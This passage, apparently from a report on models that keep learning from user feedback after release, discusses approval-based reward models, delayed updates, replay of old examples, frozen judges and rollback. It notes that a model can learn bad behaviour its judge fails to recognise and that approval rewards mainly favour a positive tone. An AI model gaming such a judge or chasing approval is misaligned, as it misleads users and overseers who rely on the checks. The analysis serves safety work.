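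The test must also measure something other than approval. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's scores for ten chat models correlated at 0.95 with changes in heart reactions in live tests. However, they recommend that the reward model be used to approve releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mainly measures a positive tone. For a parser, the obvious independent test is a set of users' questions with carefully checked gold parses. A company that learns from its users therefore still needs labelled data, though far less than training would require.

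Delaying updates gives developers time to find bad lessons and makes each lesson a smaller share of the training data. Kongsilp tried waiting for five new lessons before training, and also gave long and short attempts equal weight. Two of five runs collapsed instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. Waiting is more useful if better evidence arrives in the meantime, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking. But waiting also makes the feedback less relevant to the current model, which is why Cursor updates so often.

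Replaying old examples is the standard remedy for forgetting, but it preserves bad lessons as well as good ones. Kongsilp's collapsed run with the stricter reader kept replaying its bad lessons for 60 days. The source of the old examples therefore matters. Hardt analyses a language model trained on a mixture of real text and its own output. If a tenth of the data in each round is real and developers discard the old data, the remaining error shrinks by 10% every round. If they keep everything, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to

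$$t^{-0.1}$$

and doubling the number of rounds removes only about 7% of what is left. For a parser, it would make sense to keep replaying the original gold parses and verified corrections while letting old, unverified approvals expire. Balancing the replay across types of question might also prevent the narrowing that Kongsilp saw on τ²-bench, but nobody tested this in those runs.

If a separate, frozen judge selects what a model learns from, the model's decline cannot affect that selection. Kongsilp's first reader had almost the same accuracy on a fixed set of reactions at the start and end of its runs (82.6% and 82.8%). However, a larger reader would not necessarily recognise polite dissatisfaction. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the stricter reader's training data mistook half of the politely unhappy reactions for approval. No reader can find in a reaction what the user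 did not know, so a text-to-SQL system would also need checks against the database. The booking experiment suggests that a model can also learn bad behaviour that the judge does not recognise.

If developers release a bad version, they need to be able to restore an earlier one. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the release to reduce the harm quickly, then took about 24 hours to put the old model back. *Position* (2026), which argues for continual learning after release, recommends constant testing and monitoring, but also recommends treating saved models as evolving rather than as separate versions. That would make rollback difficult unless developers kept copies. Restoring the old weights is also not enough if the examples the bad version learned from remain in the replay data, because the next update would train the old model on them again.
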